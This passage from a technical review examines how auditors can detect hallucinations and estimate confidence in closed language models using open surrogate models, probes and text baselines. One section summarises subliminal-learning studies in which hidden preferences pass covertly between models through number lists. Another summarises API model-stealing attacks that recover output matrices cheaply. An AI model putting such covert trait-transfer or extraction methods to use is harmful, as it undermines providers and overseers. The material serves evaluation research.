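If an answer token gives 0.6 of its attention to the report and 0.4 to the question and earlier answer tokens, its ratio is 0.6. Each head has its own ratio, and a classifier learns which heads' ratios help detect hallucinations.

The best classifier was TabPFNv2, a model pretrained on many small tables of data. Its AUC averaged 0.72 on questions about product manuals, 0.82 on expert-level questions and 0.81 on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Logistic regression averaged only 0.01 lower, so an auditor can start with that simpler method. Belikova and colleagues say that small open models used in this way match or outperform GPT-4o-based evaluators. Those evaluators read only text, but they also weren't trained on the datasets, so this comparison has the same weakness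 as Tan and colleagues' comparison with the prompted Qwen3-0.6B. Neither comparison includes a small text encoder trained on the same labels.

Their most practical finding is that performance levelled off at about 250 labelled answers, which a small audit team could label. The number of hallucinations among them also matters. If 5 percent of the fund's answers were unfaithful, a random sample of 250 would contain only about 12 or 13 hallucinations, and the auditor would need about 2,000 random answers to find 100. Choosing answers that a text classifier flags as suspicious would be quicker, but the training set would then include few of the hallucinations that the classifier misses.

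### Reading sparse features and editing the source

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He et al., 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that uses features people can inspect, which help an auditor see what the surrogate reacted to. RAGLens passes the surrogate's vector at each answer token through a sparse autoencoder and keeps each feature's highest value across the answer, so that a response to one invented number isn't averaged away. It then selects the 1,000 or so features with the most mutual information with the hallucination label. A final model learns a separate curve for each selected feature and adds up the curves' values, so the auditor can see how much each feature contributed to the score.

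One autoencoder feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to specific numbers and times that the source does not support. In one example, an answer says a person is 34, but the source never mentions their age, and the feature activates on the words just before the number. An auditor can look at that passage and decide whether the claim is in fact unsupported. An auditor who needs only the score may not need the autoencoder. Raw hidden states worked about as well as the autoencoder's features when the classifier could use many dimensions, and worse only when it had few.

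Xiong and colleagues compared their detector with ReDeEP on the same models' answers, which Singh and colleagues did not do. When Llama-2-7B processed its own RAGTruth answers, their detector had an AUC of 0.84 and ReDeEP had 0.75. For Llama-2-13B, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.82. Both detectors had access to the generator in these tests, so the results give a target for surrogates but don't show that surrogates can reach it.

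They also ran a cross-model test, in which detectors built on several open models read answers from a range of other models, including closed ones. The detectors consistently judged faithfulness better than the same models did when asked to reason about it step by step. Larger surrogates generally did better, and Qwen3-0.6B lagged. This conflicts with Singh and colleagues' finding that size hardly matters, possibly because RAGLens has no text classifier or word-overlap score to compensate for a weak surrogate, though neither study tested this explanation. Until someone does, an auditor planning to rely on activations alone should try more than one size.

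The choice of training data mattered even more. With Llama-2-7B as the surrogate, a detector trained on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.88 on RAGTruth, and 0.80 and 0.76 on two summarisation datasets it had not seen. A detector trained on one of those two datasets, which contains summaries by older systems, had an AUC of only 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing. Pooling may again have raised the 0.88, since the AUCs averaged 0.85 when Xiong and colleagues trained and tested on each of the three RAGTruth tasks separately.

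In their most useful experiment for an audit, Xiong and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the source. An article dated eligibility for a medal back to January 1 without giving a year, and a model's summary gave the date as January 1, 2021. A feature for unsupported numbers was highly active on that date. Its activation dropped when the researchers added "2021" to the article, but stayed high when they added "2023" instead. Because the answer stayed the same, the feature was responding to the relation between the answer and the source, not to the answer's style or author. The evidence is thin, with one feature and one example from each of three tasks. In the question-answering example, removing the source also lowered the activation, so a feature like this could miss every invented number if the source passages failed to load.

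The fund's auditor can run the same check on any surrogate score. If the auditor changes 18 to 23 throughout the surrogate's copy of the report but leaves the answer at "18 percent", the hallucination score should rise. If it hardly changes, the score doesn't reflect whether the answer's figure matches the report, and the auditor should not rely on it for numbers. The check requires no queries to the target, so it cannot replace giving the altered report to the target itself.

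## Estimating the closed model's confidence and training the surrogate to imitate it

Most of the detectors in the last section learn from labelled answers. A simpler method needs no labels and uses only the surrogate's token probabilities. If a closed model doesn't return the probability of its own answer, the auditor can estimate its confidence by computing the probability that an open model gives to the same words. The auditor can then check the answers with the lowest estimated confidence first.

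Suppose the fund's model answered the emissions question without the report and wrote "Emissions shrank 18 percent". A surrogate processes the question and the answer, and gives these invented probabilities at two positions:

| Position | Surrogate's probabilities | −log p of the target's word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | fell 0.95, dropped 0.04, shrank 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.22 |
| Figure | 18 0.30, 20 0.30, 15 0.20, 12 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

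Judged by probability, the most suspicious word is "shrank", but only because the surrogate would have written "fell". The entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how widely the surrogate spreads its probability over the possible tokens. It doesn't depend on which word the target chose, so it is low at the verb and high at the figure, where four numbers are about equally likely. It would be just as high there if the target had written "20". Both scores measure the surrogate's uncertainty rather than the target's, and a target that had memorised the figure might have given "18" a probability of 0.99.

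### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-4

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared their method, which draws repeated samples from the target, with a baseline that uses a surrogate's probabilities. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, without a source document, so "hallucination" here means a false statement. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73 percent.

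The first two columns of results give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a detector goes from catching few cases to catching all of them. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of positive cases. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation |
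|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average −log p | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-30B's average −log p | 75.4 | 41.3 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA-30B's highest −log p | 74.0 | 31.1 | −0.23 |
| LLaMA-30B's average entropy | 80.8 | 43.0 | 0.34 |
| Repeated sampling | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

LLaMA's probabilities were barely better than guessing at finding false sentences. Scoring each sentence by its least likely word even gave a negative correlation, so passages with more surprising words tended to be slightly more accurate. Entropy worked better. Other surrogates, including OPT-30B and GPT-NeoX, performed close to chance. Manakul and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in style, since a surrogate can assign a low probability to a common word if it would have phrased the sentence differently.

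The best version of repeated sampling drew 20 more passages from GPT-3 and used ChatGPT to check each sentence of the original passage against them. It outperformed even GPT-3's own probabilities, so an auditor who can still query the target has little reason to prefer a surrogate's probabilities for this purpose.

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, got better results from a surrogate on multiple-choice questions, where phrasing matters less. They took GPT-4's answers to up to 250 questions from each of 12 datasets and used Llama 2 70B for the confidence scores. Each score is the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer. If GPT-4 picks B while Llama 2 gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.20, GPT-4's answer gets a confidence of 0.70. The score would be the same whichever option GPT-4 picked, so it can rank questions by difficulty but cannot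 separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Their main measure, which they call AUC, differs from the AUC used so far. It is the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, and the table lists it as selective accuracy. Suppose four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The accuracy is 100 percent for the first answer and for the first two, 67 percent for the first three, and 75 percent for all four, which averages 85 percent. The ordinary AUC is 0.67, because the wrong answer ranks below two of the three right ones. With random confidence scores, GPT-4's selective accuracy would equal its overall accuracy, 73.5 percent.

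| Confidence in GPT-4's answers | Selective accuracy | Ordinary AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.65 |
| Llama 2's confidence in its own answer | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| Both combined | 83.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence over repeated samples | 82.8% | 0.72 |
| Repeated samples combined with Llama 2 | 84.6% | 0.74 |

On its own, the surrogate was only slightly better than asking GPT-4 how confident it was. The combination is a weighted average:

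$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{GPT-4}} + \alpha\,C_{\text{Llama}}$$

The best weight on Llama 2's confidence was $\alpha = 0.4$, but a weight of almost zero gave 86 percent of the gain in selective accuracy. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions, so Llama 2's confidence helped mostly by breaking ties. If Llama 2's confidence is 0.95 on one of these questions and 0.40 on another, a weight of 0.001 gives combined scores of 0.90005 and 0.89950, which is enough to rank them.

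Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared difficulty. GPT-4's correctness on a question had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with that of the weaker 13B version. In Ashuach and colleagues' terms, such difficulty is public information, which is enough to predict behaviour. Shrivastava and colleagues go further and conclude that surrogate probabilities can estimate GPT-4's internal confidence. But GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so the experiments tested only whether the scores predicted correct answers.

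The method did worst on questions that models tend to get wrong in the same way. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to elicit false answers, Llama 2's ordinary AUC was below 0.55, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's stated confidence. The method was also less informative for stronger targets, with an average AUC of 0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.67 for Claude 1.3 and 0.66 for GPT-4. Three targets are too few to establish a trend, but an auditor of a 2026 model should not assume that the same questions will be difficult for a much weaker surrogate.

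### Training the surrogate on the target's answers

An auditor can try to bring the surrogate closer to the target by fine-tuning it on the target's answers. This requires only text: a set of prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the target gave. Training adjusts the surrogate to make those answers more likely, by reducing the average of $-\log p_S(y \mid x)$. If the answers are a fair sample of what the target writes, this average has two parts:

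$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[-\log p_S(y \mid x)\right] = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

The target's entropy $H(p_T)$ is fixed, so training can reduce only the KL divergence. Suppose the target answers "18" in seven samples out of ten and "20" in the other three, while the surrogate gives those answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The loss is then 1.33. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which the surrogate reaches when it gives "18" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.3.

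On this question, the trained surrogate only reproduces what the samples already showed. Training would save queries if the surrogate also learned how confident the target is on other questions. The surrogate may learn the target's phrasing and some general habits, but it is unlikely to learn from a few hundred answers on other topics whether the target has memorised one utility's emissions.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, called a discriminator, to this kind of training. In its method, DisAAD, the surrogate is a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and the discriminator is based on GPT-2. The discriminator learns to distinguish the surrogate's answers from the target's, while the surrogate learns both to predict the target's tokens and to produce answers that the discriminator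 classifies as the target's. The surrogate is trained with LoRA, which keeps its original weights fixed and changes only small added matrices.

The main experiments used 100 prompts with ten answers each, and performance levelled off after about 50 prompts. Half the prompts came from a collection of real conversations and half from the dataset used for testing, so an auditor would need questions typical of the client's use. The researchers sampled 15 answers to each prompt and discarded the five least similar to the answer the target gave at nearly zero temperature, a setting that makes it pick its most likely words.

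This filtering helps the surrogate imitate typical answers, but it can hide the target's uncertainty. If ten of the 15 answers say "18" and five say "20", the filter could keep only those with "18". The surrogate would then learn to give "18" a probability near 1, when the target's probability for it was about two thirds.

After training, the surrogate processes a stored answer once, and a formula turns its logits into a reliability score. One component of the score, called epistemic uncertainty, is meant to show gaps in the model's knowledge. For the $K$ tokens with the highest logits, it is

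$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max(z_k, 0) + 1\right)}$$

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, but epistemic uncertainty also depends on their overall level. With two tokens, logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 2, 88 and 12 percent, but the uncertainty is 2/24, or 0.08, for the first pair and 2/8, or 0.25, for the second. Training on the target's text therefore doesn't push the surrogate's overall logit level toward the target's. Even a surrogate with exactly the target's probabilities could have a different epistemic uncertainty, so this part of the score describes the surrogate rather than the target.

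The table shows AUCs for separating right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA. The first column of results comes from a similar logit-based method applied to the target itself.

| Target | Target's own logits | Untrained surrogate | Trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4 | not available | 0.778 | 0.808 |

Most of the performance came without training, which added only two to three points. These gains are modest, given that the reported margins on the trained scores are one to three points. The newest target is Qwen3-32B, and the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so these results provide little evidence about the closed models of late 2026.

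Both surrogates also did better than the logits of the target, LLaMA2-70B, which scored about 0.72. A perfect copy of those logits would have scored the same, so the surrogates' advantage must come from something other than estimating the target's confidence accurately. Perhaps the smaller model is less sure of popular errors. Cui and colleagues chose small surrogates partly because larger models tend to be overconfident, and in their tests an 8B surrogate did slightly worse than the 3B one.

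An auditor therefore has to decide whether the score should estimate the target's confidence or catch its errors. A surrogate that imitated the target perfectly would also be confident in the target's habitual mistakes, which is right for estimating confidence but unhelpful for catching errors. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B's own logits scored 0.752 and the trained surrogate 0.694, perhaps because the target's memory matters more there. LLaMA2-70B's own logits had no such advantage.

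The headline comparison with repeated sampling looks stronger than it is. For GPT-4, the paper reports an 18.2 percent improvement in AUC over the best sampling method, from 0.62 to 0.73 across three datasets, but the test did not include SelfCheckGPT. The precision-recall results also look inconsistent. On biomedical questions, one sampling method and the entropy of LLaMA2-70B's own tokens both had an AUC of 0.60, but their precision-recall areas were 48 and 69. Precision-recall area depends heavily on the share of correct answers, so the two results may come from different sets of answers.

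Cui and colleagues checked the imitation in two ways. The discriminator's scores for the two models' answers became almost equal, and most of the surrogate's answers on validation prompts had a semantic similarity above 0.9 to the target's. Both checks compare text, so neither shows whether the surrogate's hidden states became more like the target's.

### Why better imitation can leave the internals different

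The theory above gives a reason for doubt, since this training reduces KL divergence, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations. Research on subliminal learning adds evidence from language models. In a typical experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model continues lists of numbers under instructions to be obsessed with cats. A student model trained on those lists sometimes starts to favour cats, although the lists never mention them.

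According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues explained this effect by the two models' shared starting weights, and found no transfer between models that started from independent weights. A simplified calculation shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose fine-tuning moves the teacher from weights $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Let $\mathbf{J}$ describe how the model's outputs on the number lists change with its weights near $\theta_0$. A student that also starts at $\theta_0$ differs from the teacher by about $\mathbf{J}\Delta$ in its outputs, and one small training step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

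$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\Delta, \qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert \mathbf{J}\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and usually move partly along it, even though the training text has nothing to do with cats. A student with other starting weights has a different $\mathbf{J}$, and the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

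Tang and colleagues found that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. They gave small Pythia models a preference for an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on the sequences. The table gives the share of training runs in which the student favoured the animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability in those runs.

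| Student compared with teacher | Runs above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, but it was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model. Same-model pairs also showed the largest effect in a second family, OLMo, with a median of 9.6 points. OLMo pairs that shared only their starting weights had no advantage, so a close match may depend on all of pretraining. The effect also appeared when training updated all of a model's weights, which is evidence against LoRA being the cause.

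An auditor's surrogate normally resembles the students in the lower rows, because it starts from different weights and often has a different size and architecture. Training it on the fund's stored answers would teach it what those answers contain, but the table suggests that it would pick up much less of whatever else in the target influenced them. This argument is indirect, because the experiments measured preferences, not activations, and mostly used models with 160 million parameters. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

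When students instead learned from the teacher's token probabilities, preferences passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for matching ones. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. Limiting training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens still transferred the preference. Much of the signal came from the animal names themselves. Removing them from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. An auditor would find this training hard to copy, because commercial APIs don't normally score text that the customer supplies.

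Text can contain clues about its author that no reader would notice. Tang and colleagues recorded only how often the teacher used each number, then drew new sequences at random from those frequencies. These sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer within the same Pythia model, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A large log of answers may therefore contain more information about the target than any single answer, but a surrogate with different weights may not be able to learn it.

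### Recovering the last layer from full probabilities

In one case, an auditor can recover part of the target's internal state without a surrogate. A language model typically computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a fixed matrix $\mathbf{W}$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $\mathbf{h}$ has 4,096 numbers, every list of 100,000 logits lies in the same subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. With enough complete lists, an auditor can recover this subspace and its dimension, and can determine the matrix and the hidden states up to an unknown invertible matrix $\mathbf{A}$, as in the identifiability proof. Probabilities work almost as well, because at each position their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all tokens.

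Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this structure on commercial models. For under $20, they recovered the whole matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that their hidden dimensions are 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096. They also showed how to use the same structure to detect some kinds of model update and identify which model produced a complete output, which would help an auditor who suspects that a provider has changed the model.

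A later refinement reduces the uncertainty about $\mathbf{A}$. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the model's final rescaling step places its hidden states on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only rotations and reflections unknown, which preserve distances, so the auditor can compare the distances between hidden states.

These results require log-probabilities for many tokens at each position. Even when the output matrix is known up to $\mathbf{A}$, recovering a hidden state of 4,096 numbers requires the log-probabilities of at least 4,097 tokens at that position. A list of 20 alternatives gives only 19 independent log-ratios. The APIs described at the start return a limited number of alternatives or none, so a paying customer cannot directly recover a current flagship model's last-layer states. A provider could supply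 full probabilities under a research agreement, but this would reveal the output matrix up to a change of basis.

Such agreement would give the fund's auditor evidence about the target, but only about its last layer, which could be the same whether the figure came from page 40 or from memory.

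## Testing the substitution on open models first

An auditor cannot compare a surrogate's activations with those of a closed target, but can make the comparison on a pair of open models. One serves as the surrogate and the other as a stand-in for the closed target. The auditor runs the whole surrogate pipeline on the stand-in's answers without using its weights, then reads the stand-in's activations to measure what the pipeline missed.

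### How to run the test

The stand-in should differ from the surrogate about as much as the closed target does. If the fund's target is a Claude model and its surrogate is gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 31B would be a reasonable stand-in, because it is larger and newer than the surrogate and comes from another developer. Using gpt-oss-120b would make the test too easy. The test has four steps:

1. The stand-in answers several thousand questions like the client's, and the auditor saves its tokens.
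2. The auditor deletes whatever the closed model's API would hide, such as the reasoning, and runs the surrogate over the remaining text.
3. The auditor chooses the surrogate's layer, classifier and alarm threshold, and records them.
4. Only then does the auditor run the stand-in over its full input with teacher forcing and train the same kind of classifier on its activations.

The label depends on the claim. For a claim about the text, people mark whether the report supports each answer. For a claim about behaviour, the label is whether the stand-in answered correctly. The fund's own question needs an experiment, in which the auditor changes 18 to 23 throughout the report, asks the stand-in again and records whether its answer changes to match.

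The test then compares four predictors of the same label: a self-probe on the stand-in's activations, an external probe on the surrogate's, a classifier on a text encoder's output, and a language model that judges the text. All four should learn from the same labelled examples. The table gives invented AUCs for two possible results.

| Predictor | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-probe | 0.84 | 0.84 |
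| External probe | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Text encoder | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Text judge | 0.80 | 0.65 |

In result A, the surrogate does almost as well as the stand-in's own activations, but so does the text encoder, so the auditor has no reason to run a surrogate. In result B, the surrogate's activations add something to the text baselines but miss much of what real access would provide. The surrogate would look better in A if a study reported only the first two rows, and better in B if it reported only the last three.

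### Holding out whole generators and whole domains

If the auditor splits the data at random, near-copies of the test questions can end up in the training set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this mistake inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. Each source item had produced several rows, and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. The auditor can avoid this by keeping everything that comes from one question on the same side of the split. For the fund, everything from one company's report should also stay on one side.

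*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes two such controls for a probe that detects errors. One holds out whole base problems, so that no template appears in both training and testing. The other trains the probe on four types of error and tests it on a fifth.

Holding out a whole domain is a harder test. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained and tested on ARC, a set of science questions, detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.69. A probe trained on mathematics problems scored 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC. A fund that trained a detector on emissions questions and used it on pension liabilities could see a similar drop.

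Testing a detector on models left out of its training shows whether it works on unfamiliar models, as the closed target will be. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether a model's answer was correct, given the question, the answer and the model's name. They trained it on eight models' answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested it on answers from two others. On Phi-3-mini's answers it reached an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3-32B's answers, the corresponding AUCs were 0.877 and 0.876.

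The predictor transferred less well to new datasets than to new models. When Xiao and colleagues applied the MMLU predictor to trivia questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with an AUC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the other predictor. Adjusting them with 5 percent of the trivia data reduced the error to 3 points. An auditor who checks only AUC would miss this kind of error, which can put an alarm threshold in the wrong place.

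The predictor takes in text and outputs a probability, so it is closer to a trained text judge than to a probe on activations. Its success supports the idea that one model can learn to predict another's mistakes, but does not show that doing so requires looking at activations.

### How agreement between models hides the difference

Suppose the stand-in and the surrogate answer the same 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them they are both right or both wrong. A probe that perfectly predicts whether the *surrogate* will be right will predict the stand-in's correctness with 80 percent accuracy, because it will be wrong only on the 200 questions where the models differ. The table compares this probe with one that predicts the stand-in's own correctness with 80 percent accuracy on every kind of question.

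| Correct predictions | 800 questions where the models agree | 200 where they differ | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the surrogate's correctness perfectly | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Probe reading the stand-in's correctness at 80% | 640 | 160 | 800 |

The overall scores are equal, although only the second probe contains information specific to the stand-in. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored their probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other wrongly. They trained the probes on all the questions. Within the subset the two models' labels are opposites, so a probe trained only there could score perfectly by detecting whether the surrogate was correct and predicting the opposite.

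The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in turn as the target, with the other two and an 8-billion-parameter embedding model as external sources. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes read activations from every fifth layer at the last token of the question. The main probe was linear, and a second version was a small neural network (an MLP) with one hidden layer of 100 units.

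Self-probes had no reliable advantage over external probes on the full test sets. Gemma's self-probes did better on factual questions by about 0.02 in AUC, but Gemma's activations were also unusually good at predicting the other models' correctness, so Gemma may simply represent questions better. The models agreed on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones, so the problem shown in the table could be hiding a real difference.

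Self-probes beat the best external probe on the disagreement subsets in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, both with linear probes and with MLPs. They had no advantage in mathematics. The appendix repeats the comparison with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and another external source. The table gives the self-probe's lead in AUC on the disagreement subsets, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant lead.

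| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 / 0.056* | 0.034* / 0.081* | 0.025* / 0.035* | −0.010 / 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* / 0.065* | 0.018* / 0.030* | 0.020* / 0.042* | −0.011 / −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 / 0.033 | 0.015* / 0.039* | 0.015* / 0.031* | −0.004 / 0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.022* / 0.012 | 0.015* / 0.045* | −0.009 / 0.001 |

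The factual advantage holds against the stronger competition in most cells, but not on Mintaka for either Qwen model. The appendix text describes Qwen-3-32B's best-layer lead on TriviaQA as significant, but the appendix table does not mark it as such. On GSM1K, external probes beat the three smaller models' self-probes by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layer. The subsets for pairs of smaller models contain only 142 to 216 questions, so the exact size of that lead is uncertain.

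#### A significant gap between two weak probes

The appendix also gives each gap as a share of the distance between the best external probe's AUC and a perfect AUC of 1, so the AUCs themselves can be calculated. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the layer-averaged gap of 0.034 is 6.8 percent of that distance, which makes the distance 0.50. The external probe therefore scored 0.50 and the self-probe 0.53. Even at the best layer, the three smaller models' self-probes reached only about 0.53 to 0.59 on the factual subsets. An auditor with full access to these activations would have done little better than guessing on the questions where the models differed.

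The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's arguments. Questions on which models disagree tend to be hard, and Ashuach and colleagues consider whether that alone could produce the gap. They argue that extra difficulty should hurt all probes about equally, whereas the external probes got much worse and the self-probes kept their lead. But for Gemma on TriviaQA, the drops were nearly equal. The self-probe fell from about 0.75 on the full set to 0.53, and the best external probe fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The self-probes' lead is small, but it is statistically significant and appears in several models, so it probably reflects something specific to each model.

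On the disagreement subset, the self-probe may beat the external probe because the target's private information helps the self-probe or because the surrogate's private information hurts the external probe. The surrogate's information hurts because the surrogate's result on these questions is always the opposite of the target's. A text encoder gives no answers of its own, so it doesn't have this problem. If the self-probe also beats a text encoder on the same subset, the case for private information in the target is stronger.

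#### Where the gap appears

In factual tasks, the self-probe's lead was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grew with depth. This fits the idea that a model gradually retrieves facts from its own memory as it processes a question. In mathematics, the lead stayed near zero in all layers for MATH, and the self-probe mostly trailed for GSM1K. Surrogate detectors for question answering often get their best signal from attention in the later layers, the same layers where Ashuach and colleagues found that the models differed on factual questions.

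Much of what the probes detect seems to be how familiar the topic is. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's activations kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76 percent on MATH. They fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school word problems, where words like "savings account" don't indicate how hard the calculation is.

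All these probes read only the question, before the model had written anything. A surrogate in an audit also gets the report and the target's answer. The answer is evidence about the target, because a surrogate that has learned the correct figure can compare it with the answer. External probes might therefore come closer to self-probes in an audit than they did here, or overtake them. The models also had no documents to consult, so the experiment could not test whether probes can distinguish answers drawn from a report from answers drawn from memory.

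### A surrogate can succeed at a task the target failed

An experiment with a very small model shows how a high score on a surrogate can mislead. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 logic problems. The model had to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and in half of the problems the conclusion did follow. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, on logical structures that the probe had not seen in training.

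A probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from another developer, reached 0.990 on the same problems. Villuri and colleagues say this probe was trained on "Qwen3-0.6B structures". They probably mean the same set of logic problems, because a linear probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B's vectors would not fit Phi-3.5-mini's, which have a different length.

The 0.990 from Phi's activations is not evidence of what Qwen computed, because the label, whether the conclusion follows from the premises, depends only on the text. Phi can work this out itself, and it answered 92 percent of the problems correctly when asked. Its activations would have given the same 0.990 if the 1,200 answers had come from a program that always prints YES. An auditor who had only Phi's activations might report that Qwen had recognised the invalid conclusions and approved them anyway. Phi's probe gives no evidence that Qwen recognised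 them, though Qwen's own probe gives some.

A second task in the same paper shows how the report could be wrong. Qwen3-0.6B read a series of moves on a grid and had to say whether a proposed final position was correct. It again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the probe on Qwen's own activations reached only 0.58, so Qwen had apparently not worked out the position. A more capable surrogate might well have done so, and an auditor who read the right verdict from its activations could have wrongly attributed that verdict to Qwen.

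If a closed model's API returns the probabilities of YES and NO, the comparison should include them too. For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic problems, the difference between the two logits gave an AUC of 0.887 without any probe. The model favoured YES on every problem, but usually less strongly when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the decision threshold raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore available from the output probabilities.

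### Text baselines need to be strong

On the logic problems, a probe on Qwen's activations reached 0.962, well above two simple text baselines, a frozen text encoder (0.642) and a measure of word overlap (0.759). But when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached 0.817. Much of the signal came from the conclusion's wording, since a sentence with an inserted "not" often sounds less plausible. Surrogate studies can run the same check by leaving out the source document. Any performance that remains cannot come from comparing the answer with the source.

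The result was different when models wrote their own conclusions, which is closer to what an auditor deals with. A baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, such as length and format, matched or beat the probes. With correctness labels based on keywords, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With labels from two language-model judges, the baseline for a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.947 or 0.970 and the probe 0.818 or 0.837, depending on how strictly the judges marked. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and unfinished conclusions, which a reader could see without the activations.

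The labels caused part of the problem. Keyword matching counted 15.7 percent of the answers as correct, but judges marking strictly accepted only 5.5 percent. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so any representation that captures the wording will predict them, even on new kinds of problem. An auditor should check the labels by hand before comparing predictors.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that the length of a model's reasoning, the form of its answer and the difficulty of the problem also predict correctness. One way to control for difficulty is to compare correct and wrong answers sampled for the same question. Kirin did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model, reading only the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. A probe on the model's own activations scored the correct answer higher in 74 percent of the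 held-out pairs, and a text classifier fine-tuned on the same tokens did so in 72 percent. With only 73 pairs from one model, this is weak evidence about models in general, but it includes a fine-tuned text classifier as a baseline, which most surrogate studies lack.

### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

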